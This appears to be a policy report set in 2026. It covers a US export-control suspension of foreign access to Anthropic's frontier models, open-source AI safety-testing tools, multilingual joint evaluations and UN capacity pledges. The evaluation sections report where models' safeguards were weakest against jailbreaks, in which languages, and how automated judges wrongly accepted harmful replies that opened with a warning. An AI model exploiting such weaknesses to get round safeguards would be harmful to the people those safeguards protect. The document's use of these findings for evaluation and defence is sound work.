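The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

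Export lawyers call this kind of letter an "is informed" notice. The department writes privately to one company to say that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The department doesn't have to ban the export or consult anyone. The company breaks the law if it exports the item without a licence. The public did not see the wording of this letter until Bloomberg published it four days later.

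American export law also covers some transfers inside the country. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a visiting colleague from India, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department applied the same idea to AI models, so a foreign analyst visiting New York lost access, as did her colleagues in Berlin. The rules treat people as foreign if they are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations as foreign if they are incorporated elsewhere.

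The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, never its weights or code. The department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

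The department could answer that a rival can learn a model's abilities through distillation, which involves asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, and the deemed-export rules still exclude finished programs. A product therefore does not seem to fall under the rules just because someone could extract its technology slowly and with difficulty.

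The letter was also weak because the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but cut off Canadians and Germans too. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and that law may be a better basis for the cutoff.

The legal case for export controls is strongest for model weights, because handing them over is probably a release of technology. But once a state has the weights, the supplier cannot get them back. Hosted access is legally harder to control but much easier to cut off, because the supplier only has to comply with a letter. Anthropic objected to the letter it received but complied the same evening.

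### The government's reasons and the objections

The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. It also worried that users might include military-intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries, according to a Reuters report in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

According to a Korean press article, *Claude Fable 5 suspension*, the Washington Post reported that the order followed suspicions about Chinese ties at a Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos. Anthropic's account mentions only the safeguards, though both accounts could be true. If the Post is right, suspicions about one company led to every other foreign partner losing access, no matter how careful they had been.

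Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale could do the same things, and that applying the government's standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, since it had filed to sell shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. Still, it said the letter gave no details of the danger, which made the government's view hard for outsiders to check.

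Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former administration official, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

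Hostility to one company cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners in the same month. OpenAI was responding to a request, however, while Anthropic had to obey an order. A ministry in Berlin or Seoul can do little about either kind of restriction, and its access may depend on a quarrel between an American company and an American president that doesn't involve it.

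More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban hampered legitimate defensive work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Others argued that limiting access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). Their argument is plausible because criminals could keep using other models, while law-abiding hospitals and banks had to stop.

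The direct loss to defenders was probably small, though. Fable 5 did not answer questions about cybersecurity, and Opus 4.8, which answered them instead, was still available. Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, and only to a small group.

Lost time mattered more for organisations still waiting to join. ENISA received its invitation at the end of May and had the model by 10 September, a little over three months later. If other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, ENISA spent between a quarter and a half of its head start waiting. The export controls account for only 18 days of that wait.

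### How access came back

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A German engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again before most German companies could. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access through the exemption, according to a source who spoke to Reuters.

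On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, describes Mythos 5 as back only for a set of American organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the other partners, including the foreign ones. Because the licence requirement no longer applied, the remaining delay had some other cause, such as security checks or an informal understanding with the government.

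| Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview during the suspension | Mythos 5 after the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| American organisations | Dragos and Cisco confirmed that they kept it, and some banks and technology firms reportedly did too | More than 100 from 26 June |
| ENISA | Anthropic withdrew its invitation | By 10 September, without version 5.1 |
| Other foreign partners | Unclear | Dates unclear |

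The largest gap in the record is whether foreign partners kept access to Mythos Preview. The government's order did not name that older model, and Anthropic declined to explain who could still use it. Only two companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they had kept it, and both are American, as Heise reported in *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* likewise concludes that access followed the export rule. That would fit ENISA's experience, but two confirmations and one refusal are weak evidence, and a foreign partner such as a Japanese bank may have kept the model without saying so.

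Reports also differ on what ENISA lost. Heise lists it among the organisations that lost access. Techzine reported that ENISA had an invitation and learned after the order that access was no longer possible. Techzine's version fits better with the official's statement in early June that the agency could not use the model yet, so ENISA probably lost a promise of access rather than a working service.

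Some American companies went further than the order required. JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong, according to Heise. A company that faces penalties for a mistake has an incentive to exclude doubtful cases, so an export control can end up cutting off more people than the government named.

By November, it was still unclear which foreign partners could use Mythos 5. The European Commission has confirmed ENISA's access, as Newman reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). But it is hard to tell which other foreign partners had access from the reported count of about 200 Glasswing members, because it seems to include organisations that had been invited but had not yet passed the security checks.

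### Whether partners could rely on their access

Only Anthropic, which chose the members, had promised foreign partners access. The American government could stop the service and had made them no promises.

Anthropic's public wording was also vague. It wrote on 2 June that it intended to widen the programme's geographical reach, but gave no date, country or number. This is weaker than what international law calls an obligation of conduct, because stating an intention does not promise any effort. Partners presumably signed firmer contracts, which are not public. ENISA was still negotiating its terms in June, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, so there was probably no agreement to breach.

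Every partner could see the shutdown. Techzine reported in *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* that ENISA did not have the latest version, 5.1, when it began testing Mythos 5. That version difference was public, but ENISA would have needed regular testing to detect an unannounced one.

A partner that lost access had no remedy likely to work in time. If it sued Anthropic, the company could answer that the law had forced it to stop, a defence commonly available under suppliers' contracts. The partner had no contract with the Commerce Department. Only the department could grant a licence, and Anthropic was the one that needed it, so a foreign partner had no formal place in the talks. A foreign government might have complained under a trade treaty, but many trade treaties contain a security exception.

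On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the US government, arguing among other things that AI models count as informational material, which US sanctions law protects. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the lawsuit can't have shortened the suspension much.

American law overrode Anthropic's promise within hours, and it could do so again. In the letter ending the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke certain commitments. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious use.

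The American government therefore got a much more enforceable promise from Anthropic than any foreign partner did. Anthropic offered it early access to new models and their safeguards, so government testers can check some of the company's claims. If they find a breach, the department can threaten to block foreign sales again. A foreign partner can neither check those claims nor make that threat. It also bears part of the penalty if Anthropic breaks its promise to the American government, because foreign users would lose the service.

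Anthropic shut the models off for Americans too, which may have helped foreign users, because many large American companies wanted the order lifted. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners, and far fewer people with influence in Washington would have complained. After the order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider tracking which of their users are foreign. The better companies become at this, the easier it will be for the government to suspend access for foreigners alone.

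### What the allies did next

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. The issue also concerned NATO allies going into their summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Several European members wanted access to the strongest cyber models and were also building their own military AI, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), which relays an account by Politico. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos. Stanciuc expected the issue to be almost absent from the summit's official agenda.

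The allies had a fair point about common defence, because NATO members share networks and a weakness in one endangers the rest. But such weaknesses also give Washington a reason for caution, since a spy in a poorly secured ministry could use that ministry's access to Mythos.

European organisations had begun looking for other suppliers before the order. In May, the French company Mistral was reportedly discussing a cybersecurity model with European banks. OpenAI approached the EU the same month. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same.

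By November 2026, OpenAI said it had provided its cyber models to NATO's communications agency, ENISA, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Its programme for cyber defenders, Daybreak, gives approved organisations access to advanced models for security work. Ukraine's digital ministry was using Daybreak to find and repair flaws in civilian systems.

OpenAI also published some results. ENISA had used its models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and all four now have published fixes. Poland's response team found six in the operating system of MikroTik routers, and the manufacturer released fixes that stopped attacks already under way. In a joint review of 27 software projects by ENISA and the EU's own response team, the software's maintainers examined 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. That review also used other companies' models,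 so its results are only partly due to OpenAI's.

OpenAI said NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The total includes repeated reading, and a model checking a large program may read the same code many times. The figure shows that NATO used the service heavily, but not that its networks became safer, so the repaired routers are better evidence of improved security.

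A second American supplier protects an ally if the first refuses access. ENISA had OpenAI's models before Anthropic gave it access to Mythos, so it still had an advanced model during the delay. But Daybreak is also hosted access, and the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same kind of letter. An ally that wants protection against a cutoff by the US government needs a supplier elsewhere, such as Mistral, or a model whose weights it already holds. Either might be weaker than Mythos, but a response team in the middle of an attack could be better off with a weaker model that keeps running.

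Joint purchasing or development might make such a model affordable. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. The Commission's success with ENISA lends this some support, since the Commission was negotiating for 27 countries.

### States that are neither allies nor large markets

Most states had no place in Glasswing. An official in Rwanda who asked Fable 5 about a software flaw before 12 June would have got an answer from Opus 4.8. During the suspension, she could ask Opus 4.8 directly. The order made almost no difference to her for cyber defence, because Anthropic had never offered her the stronger model.

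Anthropic's way of choosing partners partly explains this. It looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and it estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Rwanda has about 14 million people, so even an attack that shut down every computer in the country would fall far short of that. Belgium has fewer people than Rwanda, but it is home to SWIFT, the network banks around the world use to send payment instructions.

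This is a defensible way to share a scarce and dangerous tool, because Rwandan banks also benefit when SWIFT repairs a flaw. However, it doesn't help secure software written only for Rwanda.

Politics probably also influenced the choice of countries. New Zealand has only about 5 million people, but it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. TechCrunch described the countries in the June expansion as friendly to the United States, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. India is not a treaty ally, but it is one of the largest markets for AI companies. However, a partner in a small country might have qualified because its software has many foreign users, so the list only suggests a political motive.

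Ukraine received Daybreak although it is neither a NATO member nor a large market. But it is fighting Russia, and American and European governments have a strong interest in keeping its systems running. Its case suggests that a country with a small market can get access when powerful states need it to be safe, which would be harder for Malawi to argue.

Preparation is another obstacle. Even with the Commission's support, ENISA needed months to agree on terms and secure arrangements. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) treats institutional capacity as an issue alongside access. A five-person response team might fail Anthropic's security requirements even if it were invited.

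Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 100,000 did, Glasswing's 200 members would be 0.2% of them. The company plans to admit more defenders through a verification programme, and it already sells Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest repairs. A small state can buy that today without an invitation. But Anthropic says checking and repairing flaws is now the slowest part of the work, and this still takes engineers.

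## Open-source safety tools and joint testing

A state can download many safety tools for free, even if no company invites it to test the newest models. Developers have published testing programs, test questions and filters under licences that let anyone keep and modify a copy. But most of the strongest models are closed, so a state needs the owner's cooperation to test one.

### Running a test with Inspect

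One of the most useful free programs for testing language models is *Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, but a state will often want to write its own.

In February 2026, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken says, literally, that she has "thrown away water" (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). A health chatbot that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. Staff at Malawi's health ministry could use Inspect to test whether a chatbot makes mistakes like this in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. The test would take five steps.

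1. *Write the task.* Staff collect, say, 50 messages from pregnant women and pair each with the advice a midwife would give.
2. *Choose how to put the questions.* A component called a solver sends each message to the model. The simplest solver sends it once and collects the reply, while others hold a longer conversation or let the model use tools.
3. *Choose the model under test.* Inspect connects to different companies' models in the same way, so the ministry can send the same 50 messages to three rival chatbots.
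4. *Score the replies.* A component called a scorer compares each reply with the midwife's advice. Good replies can be worded in many ways, so the ministry would probably use a second language model as a judge. If the judge accepts 41 of the 50 replies, the chatbot scores 82%.
5. *Read the log.* Inspect saves the messages, replies and verdicts in a file that staff can open in a web browser. They can read the nine failures and check whether the judge was right.

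Staff shouldn't skip the log, because a judge that reads Chichewa badly may approve bad advice.

The ministry could keep using Inspect even if Britain closed the institute, but its copy would become outdated. The developers released a new version on 26 September 2026 and still label the software a beta, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). When an AI company changes how outside programs connect to its models, someone has to update Inspect's code. The licence allows a programmer in Malawi to do this, so having a programmer matters more to the ministry than British goodwill.

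### A filter that follows a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a filter that lets the user decide what counts as harmful. The user supplies a policy in ordinary language and a message to check, and the model returns a verdict on whether the message breaks the policy, along with its reasoning.

For example, Malawi's ministry could write a rule that lets its chatbot describe a malaria drug's side effects but not recommend a dose. If doctors later found the rule too strict, staff could reword it without retraining the filter.

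Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, is a more conventional filter. Meta trained it on a standard list of hazards, such as violent crime and privacy violations. It labels a message "safe" or "unsafe" and names the hazard if there is one. It answers faster because it doesn't reason first, but a country worried about a hazard that isn't on the list might have to retrain it.

Anyone can download the weights of both filters. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard has about 20 billion parameters and runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. OpenAI cautioned that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Even with a clear policy, the model won't filter Chichewa text well if it can't understand the language.

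### ROOST and the Trusted AI Commons

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox helped launch in 2025. It mostly publishes software for people who moderate online platforms. Osprey, for example, lets a platform write rules that flag suspicious activity. A government that runs a busy online service could use this software, but it would not help the government test a frontier model.

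The Trusted AI Commons, announced at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, is meant to cover testing as well. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, it is planned as an open collection of evaluation tools, test sets, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. India hosts a small secretariat, and an informal steering group meets twice a year. By the end of February, UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed the Commons, including Brazil, Nigeria and Britain but not the United States.

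It is unclear how much the Commons now contains. When the OECD, ROOST and several partners invited developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026, they called the Commons "upcoming". They promised to feature the selected tools in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which was still gaining entries in late August. For now, a ministry looking for a tool would do better to start with the Catalogue.

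Officials have also described the project in different ways. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) recounts that, shortly before the summit, the head of India's AI Mission spoke of a repository of AI use cases. Such a repository would help countries more with using AI than with testing it.

The Commons can include openly licensed American software without the US government's consent, so the absence of the United States matters less for software than for access to American models, which no repository can store. The summit declaration calls the Commons "non-binding and voluntary", so leaving it empty would not break any commitment.

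### What suppliers keep back

Companies rarely publish the full results of their internal tests. Detailed results can show rivals what an unreleased model can do, and show attackers which tricks got past its safeguards. Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible but would still withhold test sets on weapons and cyberattacks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Published questions can be misused, and they can also end up in the training data of a model, which may then score well because it has seen the answers.

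Companies also restrict access to unreleased models because early access could reveal their commercial plans or let a model leak before its safeguards are ready. Most outsiders can therefore test a model only once it is on sale. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. None of the five that measured models' capabilities documented access to a model before its release. These projects' findings could lead a company to repair a model, but they came too late to delay its release.

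A classifier that detects instructions for making a biological weapon has usually been trained on examples of such instructions, so its training data are dangerous to share. As with any filter, an attacker could also use a copy of the classifier to practise getting past it. Suppliers keep the details of how they protect model weights secret, such as who holds the keys at a data centre, because those details would help a thief.

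None of these reasons justifies withholding a chatbot's score on ordinary health questions in Chichewa. More likely, nobody has run the test. At the New Delhi summit, leading AI companies agreed to evaluate their models in a range of languages, according to Mint's *AI Summit* (2026). But the commitment is voluntary and the companies may choose the languages, so Malawi would have no grounds for complaint if they all left out Chichewa.

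### How the institutes test together

Government institutes have also run tests together. Their network, founded in 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and, as Dias notes, the only developing country. India and China have safety institutes or agencies but are not members.

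The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It is still active, and its members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide for independent evaluators. But Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after the third, from July 2025.

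| Joint test | Led by | Subject | Kenya's documented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | A pilot that included Swahili and Yoruba | None in the analysis of those languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Safeguards of two models in ten languages | Graded replies in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity | Wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and graded replies |

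Kenya's role in the joint tests grew, but the institutes that led them ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring methods. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three tests. Poverty can't fully explain this, because they found no record of Canada running one either. Australia, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU ran some tests themselves. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run their own.

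The difference matters if Kenya later wants to repeat a test when nobody else does. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power. They propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test. This would have been easy to arrange in February 2025 because both models had downloadable weights, so Kenya would have needed suitable computers but not a company's permission.

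### What the tests found in different languages

The February 2025 test is the best evidence the network has produced on safeguards across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated most of a set of 699 English prompts into nine other languages and sent the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. A third model and people who knew the languages both graded the replies.

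On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably.

A language with plenty of training data, such as Japanese, can therefore have weak safeguards too. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the best of the other languages beat it by about 8 points with one model and 14 with the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same kind of harm, so a Kenyan ministry might gain more from choosing the safer model than from adding a filter to the other.

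The automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was to accept a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether he could run a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and advised him to consult a lawyer. The judge accepted this reply, but the human grader did not.

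The July 2025 test had a similar problem. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how the institutes used two models to judge AI agents in nine languages. Adan and colleagues report that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An automated judge saves a small institute the most work, but it may fail in the languages the institute was set up to test.

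The February 2025 results are only a rough guide to current models because they come from two older models and mostly a single run, with few graders per language. Translation also spoiled some prompts. Canada's graders noticed that one prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

Still, the general finding agrees with *SEA-SafeguardBench*, in which separate safeguard filters did worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English. The UN's scientific panel on AI has since published a brief on why testing models in local languages matters, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean Creoles. The caution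 about safety is justified, since the joint test in February 2025 covered one African language and no Creole.

### Testing groups outside government

Many countries are unlikely to have a safety institute soon, so universities and civil society groups may have to do the testing. The Global South AI Safety Research Network, also called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, began work in February 2026 to support them. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch lists five first projects:

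- test sets in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidelines for government purchasing
- methods for evaluation, including AI's effects on jobs
- an evaluation of AI tools for health workers

The purchasing guidelines could have the most effect on suppliers. If Malawi's ministry refuses to buy a chatbot that fails its Chichewa test, the seller has a reason to fix it, even without any access commitment. A small market gives a ministry little leverage over the largest companies, but more over a local firm that builds a chatbot on their models.

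Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras warned at the launch that several such networks were starting at once and would have to coordinate to avoid competing for the same few testers. India gained another independent evaluator in August 2026, when AI4Bharat and Josh Talks launched a platform that tests AI in Indian languages and accents, as reported in Business Standard's *AI4Bharat, Josh Talks launch Voice of India AI evaluation platform*.

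### What one evaluation would cost a small institute

Suppose a new institute in Malawi wants to repeat the February 2025 test in Chichewa on one current model. It translates all 699 prompts, then sends each one to the model three times in Chichewa and three times in English, producing 4,194 replies. An automated judge evaluates them all, and two people grade one reply to each prompt in each language.

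The budget below is an illustration, not a record of what the institutes spent. It assumes each reply uses 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, and that the company charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The judge costs the same per token but uses more input and less output.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and checking prompts | 13 minutes each, about 151 hours at $15 an hour | $2,270 |
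| Grading replies | 4 minutes each for two graders, about 186 hours at $15 an hour | $2,800 |
| An engineer and a study leader | One month each at $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Fees for the model and the judge | 4,194 replies, all judged | $370 |
| **Total** | | **about $13,400** |

The model fees are under 3% of the total. Even if they were ten times as high, the study would cost less than $17,000. The institute mainly needs about a month's work from each of four people, two of whom must read both Chichewa and English well. It also needs a laptop and a reliable internet connection, because the models run on the companies' computers.

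Testing a model on rented hardware can cost much more. Dias reports that graphics processors on Google's cloud cost from about $500 a month for the weakest to $64,000 for the strongest. But an institute can often pay for less than a month. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used only about 20 hours of processor time for a speech recognition study, which a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for.

Tests of AI agents also use more tokens, because an agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step. If 200 tasks take 50 steps each and the agent reads an average of 20,000 tokens per step, one run uses 200 million input tokens and costs $1,000 before output fees.

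France's institute advises evaluators with little money to first identify the decision their results will inform, then start with a light test. The Malawian institute could test the chatbot on 50 prompts before translating all 699. If the chatbot failed half of those 50, the ministry would already know not to buy it.

The next evaluation would be cheaper because the institute could reuse its translations and software. The larger difficulty is paying staff between projects. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied relied on temporary resources, such as grants, and one combined five short-term sources of computing power. An institute that has to dismiss its Chichewa graders after each study will have to hire and train new ones when the model changes. Guterres has proposed a UN fund that could help pay for local testing.

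Even an institute with secure funding depends on the company whose model it tests. Hundreds of jailbreak prompts can look like an attack, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The company can also replace the model the week after the test. The ministry can best guard against both problems before it buys the chatbot, when it can ask for a contract that permits testing and requires notice of any change to the model.

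## United Nations and summit pledges on AI safety capacity

Since 2024, governments have promised several times, in UN texts and at summits, to help poorer countries test and oversee AI. The wording usually commits nobody to a specific action. The UN has mostly done what it could do itself, such as appointing a scientific panel. Donors have not yet done their part, which includes paying for a fund that could keep testers in Malawi employed.

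### From the Global Digital Compact to New Delhi

In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles and commitments on digital technology. The compact is not a treaty, so states are not legally required to follow it.

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations, told Mark Leon Goldberg in an interview that some developing countries were suspicious of AI safety. They wondered whether rich countries would use safety as a reason to deny them AI, and they feared a repeat of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dwan thinks there is now more agreement that safety needs attention. But the suspicion may help explain why UN officials talk so much about "capacity", a word that covers data centres and university courses as well as safety testing.

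In the Compact, member states agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They also asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to find voluntary ways of financing AI skills and equipment in developing countries. The 40-member panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, according to AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva that month. Guterres also submitted his financing report. Its proposals include computing credits, fellowships and shared regional centres, according to a UN transcript of his remarks.

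These commitments were easy to check because anyone can see whether a panel has been set up. But a report on financing does not itself provide money to Malawi, and the Compact does not name any state or company that must provide it.

The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 did not fill this gap. Its main contribution to testing was the voluntary Trusted AI Commons.

### The Bridgetown Call to Action

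On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with more than 250 participants. The hosts organised it quickly. About ten weeks earlier, in mid-September, Guterres had told reporters that there was no time to prepare a summit for that month's General Assembly.

The hosts issued their own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which saved time because they didn't have to negotiate one with the other governments. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes it as a political appeal without firm funding pledges, and it was unclear at the end of the summit which states would formally endorse it.

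The Call uses weak verbs. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the hosts urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, which does not commit the hosts to spend anything themselves. The Call is also addressed to so many parties that each can wait for the others to act, and a very small increase would count as "more".

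Guterres also wants governments to agree on a framework for managing AI's risks, but accounts of his request differ. allAfrica (2026), carrying a UN News report, quotes him asking member states to "begin discussions" on it, while Xinhua reports that he urged them to develop it within a year. Governments could satisfy the first request with one meeting, but the second sets a deadline of November 2027, and everyone will be able to see whether they met it.

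The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. According to Global Issues, UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

Some of these pledges could be useful without legal force. If Malawi and Kenya tested chatbots the same way, each could learn from the other's results. Governments could also warn one another about serious incidents and near misses. Independent evaluation is harder to achieve voluntarily because a company can refuse to give evaluators access.

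Gill also told Goldberg that AI is risky wherever people deploy it without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions, not only at the frontier. This is a good reason to put testers in many countries, because the institutes in London or Singapore may never take an interest in an older model used in a Malawian clinic.

### A fund without named donors

Guterres wants to pay for some of this through a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. At the New Delhi summit he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. By the Bridgetown summit, the target was about $3 billion in initial pledges, and the Call to Action named no donors.

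Guterres said the Fund would build skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries, but did not include safety testing in that list (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). In Bridgetown, he linked the Fund more closely to oversight. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* describes it as a way to develop the skills, resources and institutions needed to oversee AI.

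The difference matters because testing would compete with much more expensive projects. If the Fund paid ten testers in each of about 25 low-income countries $4,000 a month each, it would spend $12 million a year, or $120 million over ten years, which is 4% of $3 billion. A few data centres could cost far more. Donors who care about safety would therefore do well to reserve a share of the Fund for testing at the start.

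Voluntary contributions can also vary from year to year, which makes it hard to keep trained staff. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has more secure funding because a treaty obliges its richer members to contribute.

Governments have been discussing the AI fund for about two years, since the Compact. In July 2026, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, but the fund was still a proposal in November. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are also raising money for AI in poorer countries, through the AI 10 Billion Initiative they launched in Nairobi in February 2026. UNDP (2026) reported in October that they were trying to move the initiative from launch to delivery. It is mainly about productivity, and money for it would not go to the AI fund.

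### Centres, shared chips and help on request

The UN also supports a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, to which governments nominate existing or new centres. By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By the Bridgetown summit, the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

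These figures count centres, not testers trained or models tested. A government can nominate a university laboratory that would have done the same work anyway. A better measure would be how many people from countries without a safety institute the centres have trained, and how many of them still work in testing a year later. The network could still help Malawi if, for example, a centre in Kenya took on two Malawian engineers for six months.

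Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of graphics processors, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. If ten countries shared 64 processors and kept them busy 70% of the time, each country would get about 39,000 processor-hours a year. Sunbird AI's speech recognition study in Uganda used about 20 hours, so each share would cover nearly 2,000 studies of that size. A small pool could therefore support a lot of testing, but training a large model would quickly use it up.

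A shared pool of processors would help most with models that anyone can download, since extra processors do not give anyone access to a closed model. Members would also become dependent on the country that hosts the processors, which could cut off its neighbours. They would need to agree on how to divide computing time and handle disputes. They would probably also buy American-designed chips, which are subject to American export controls.

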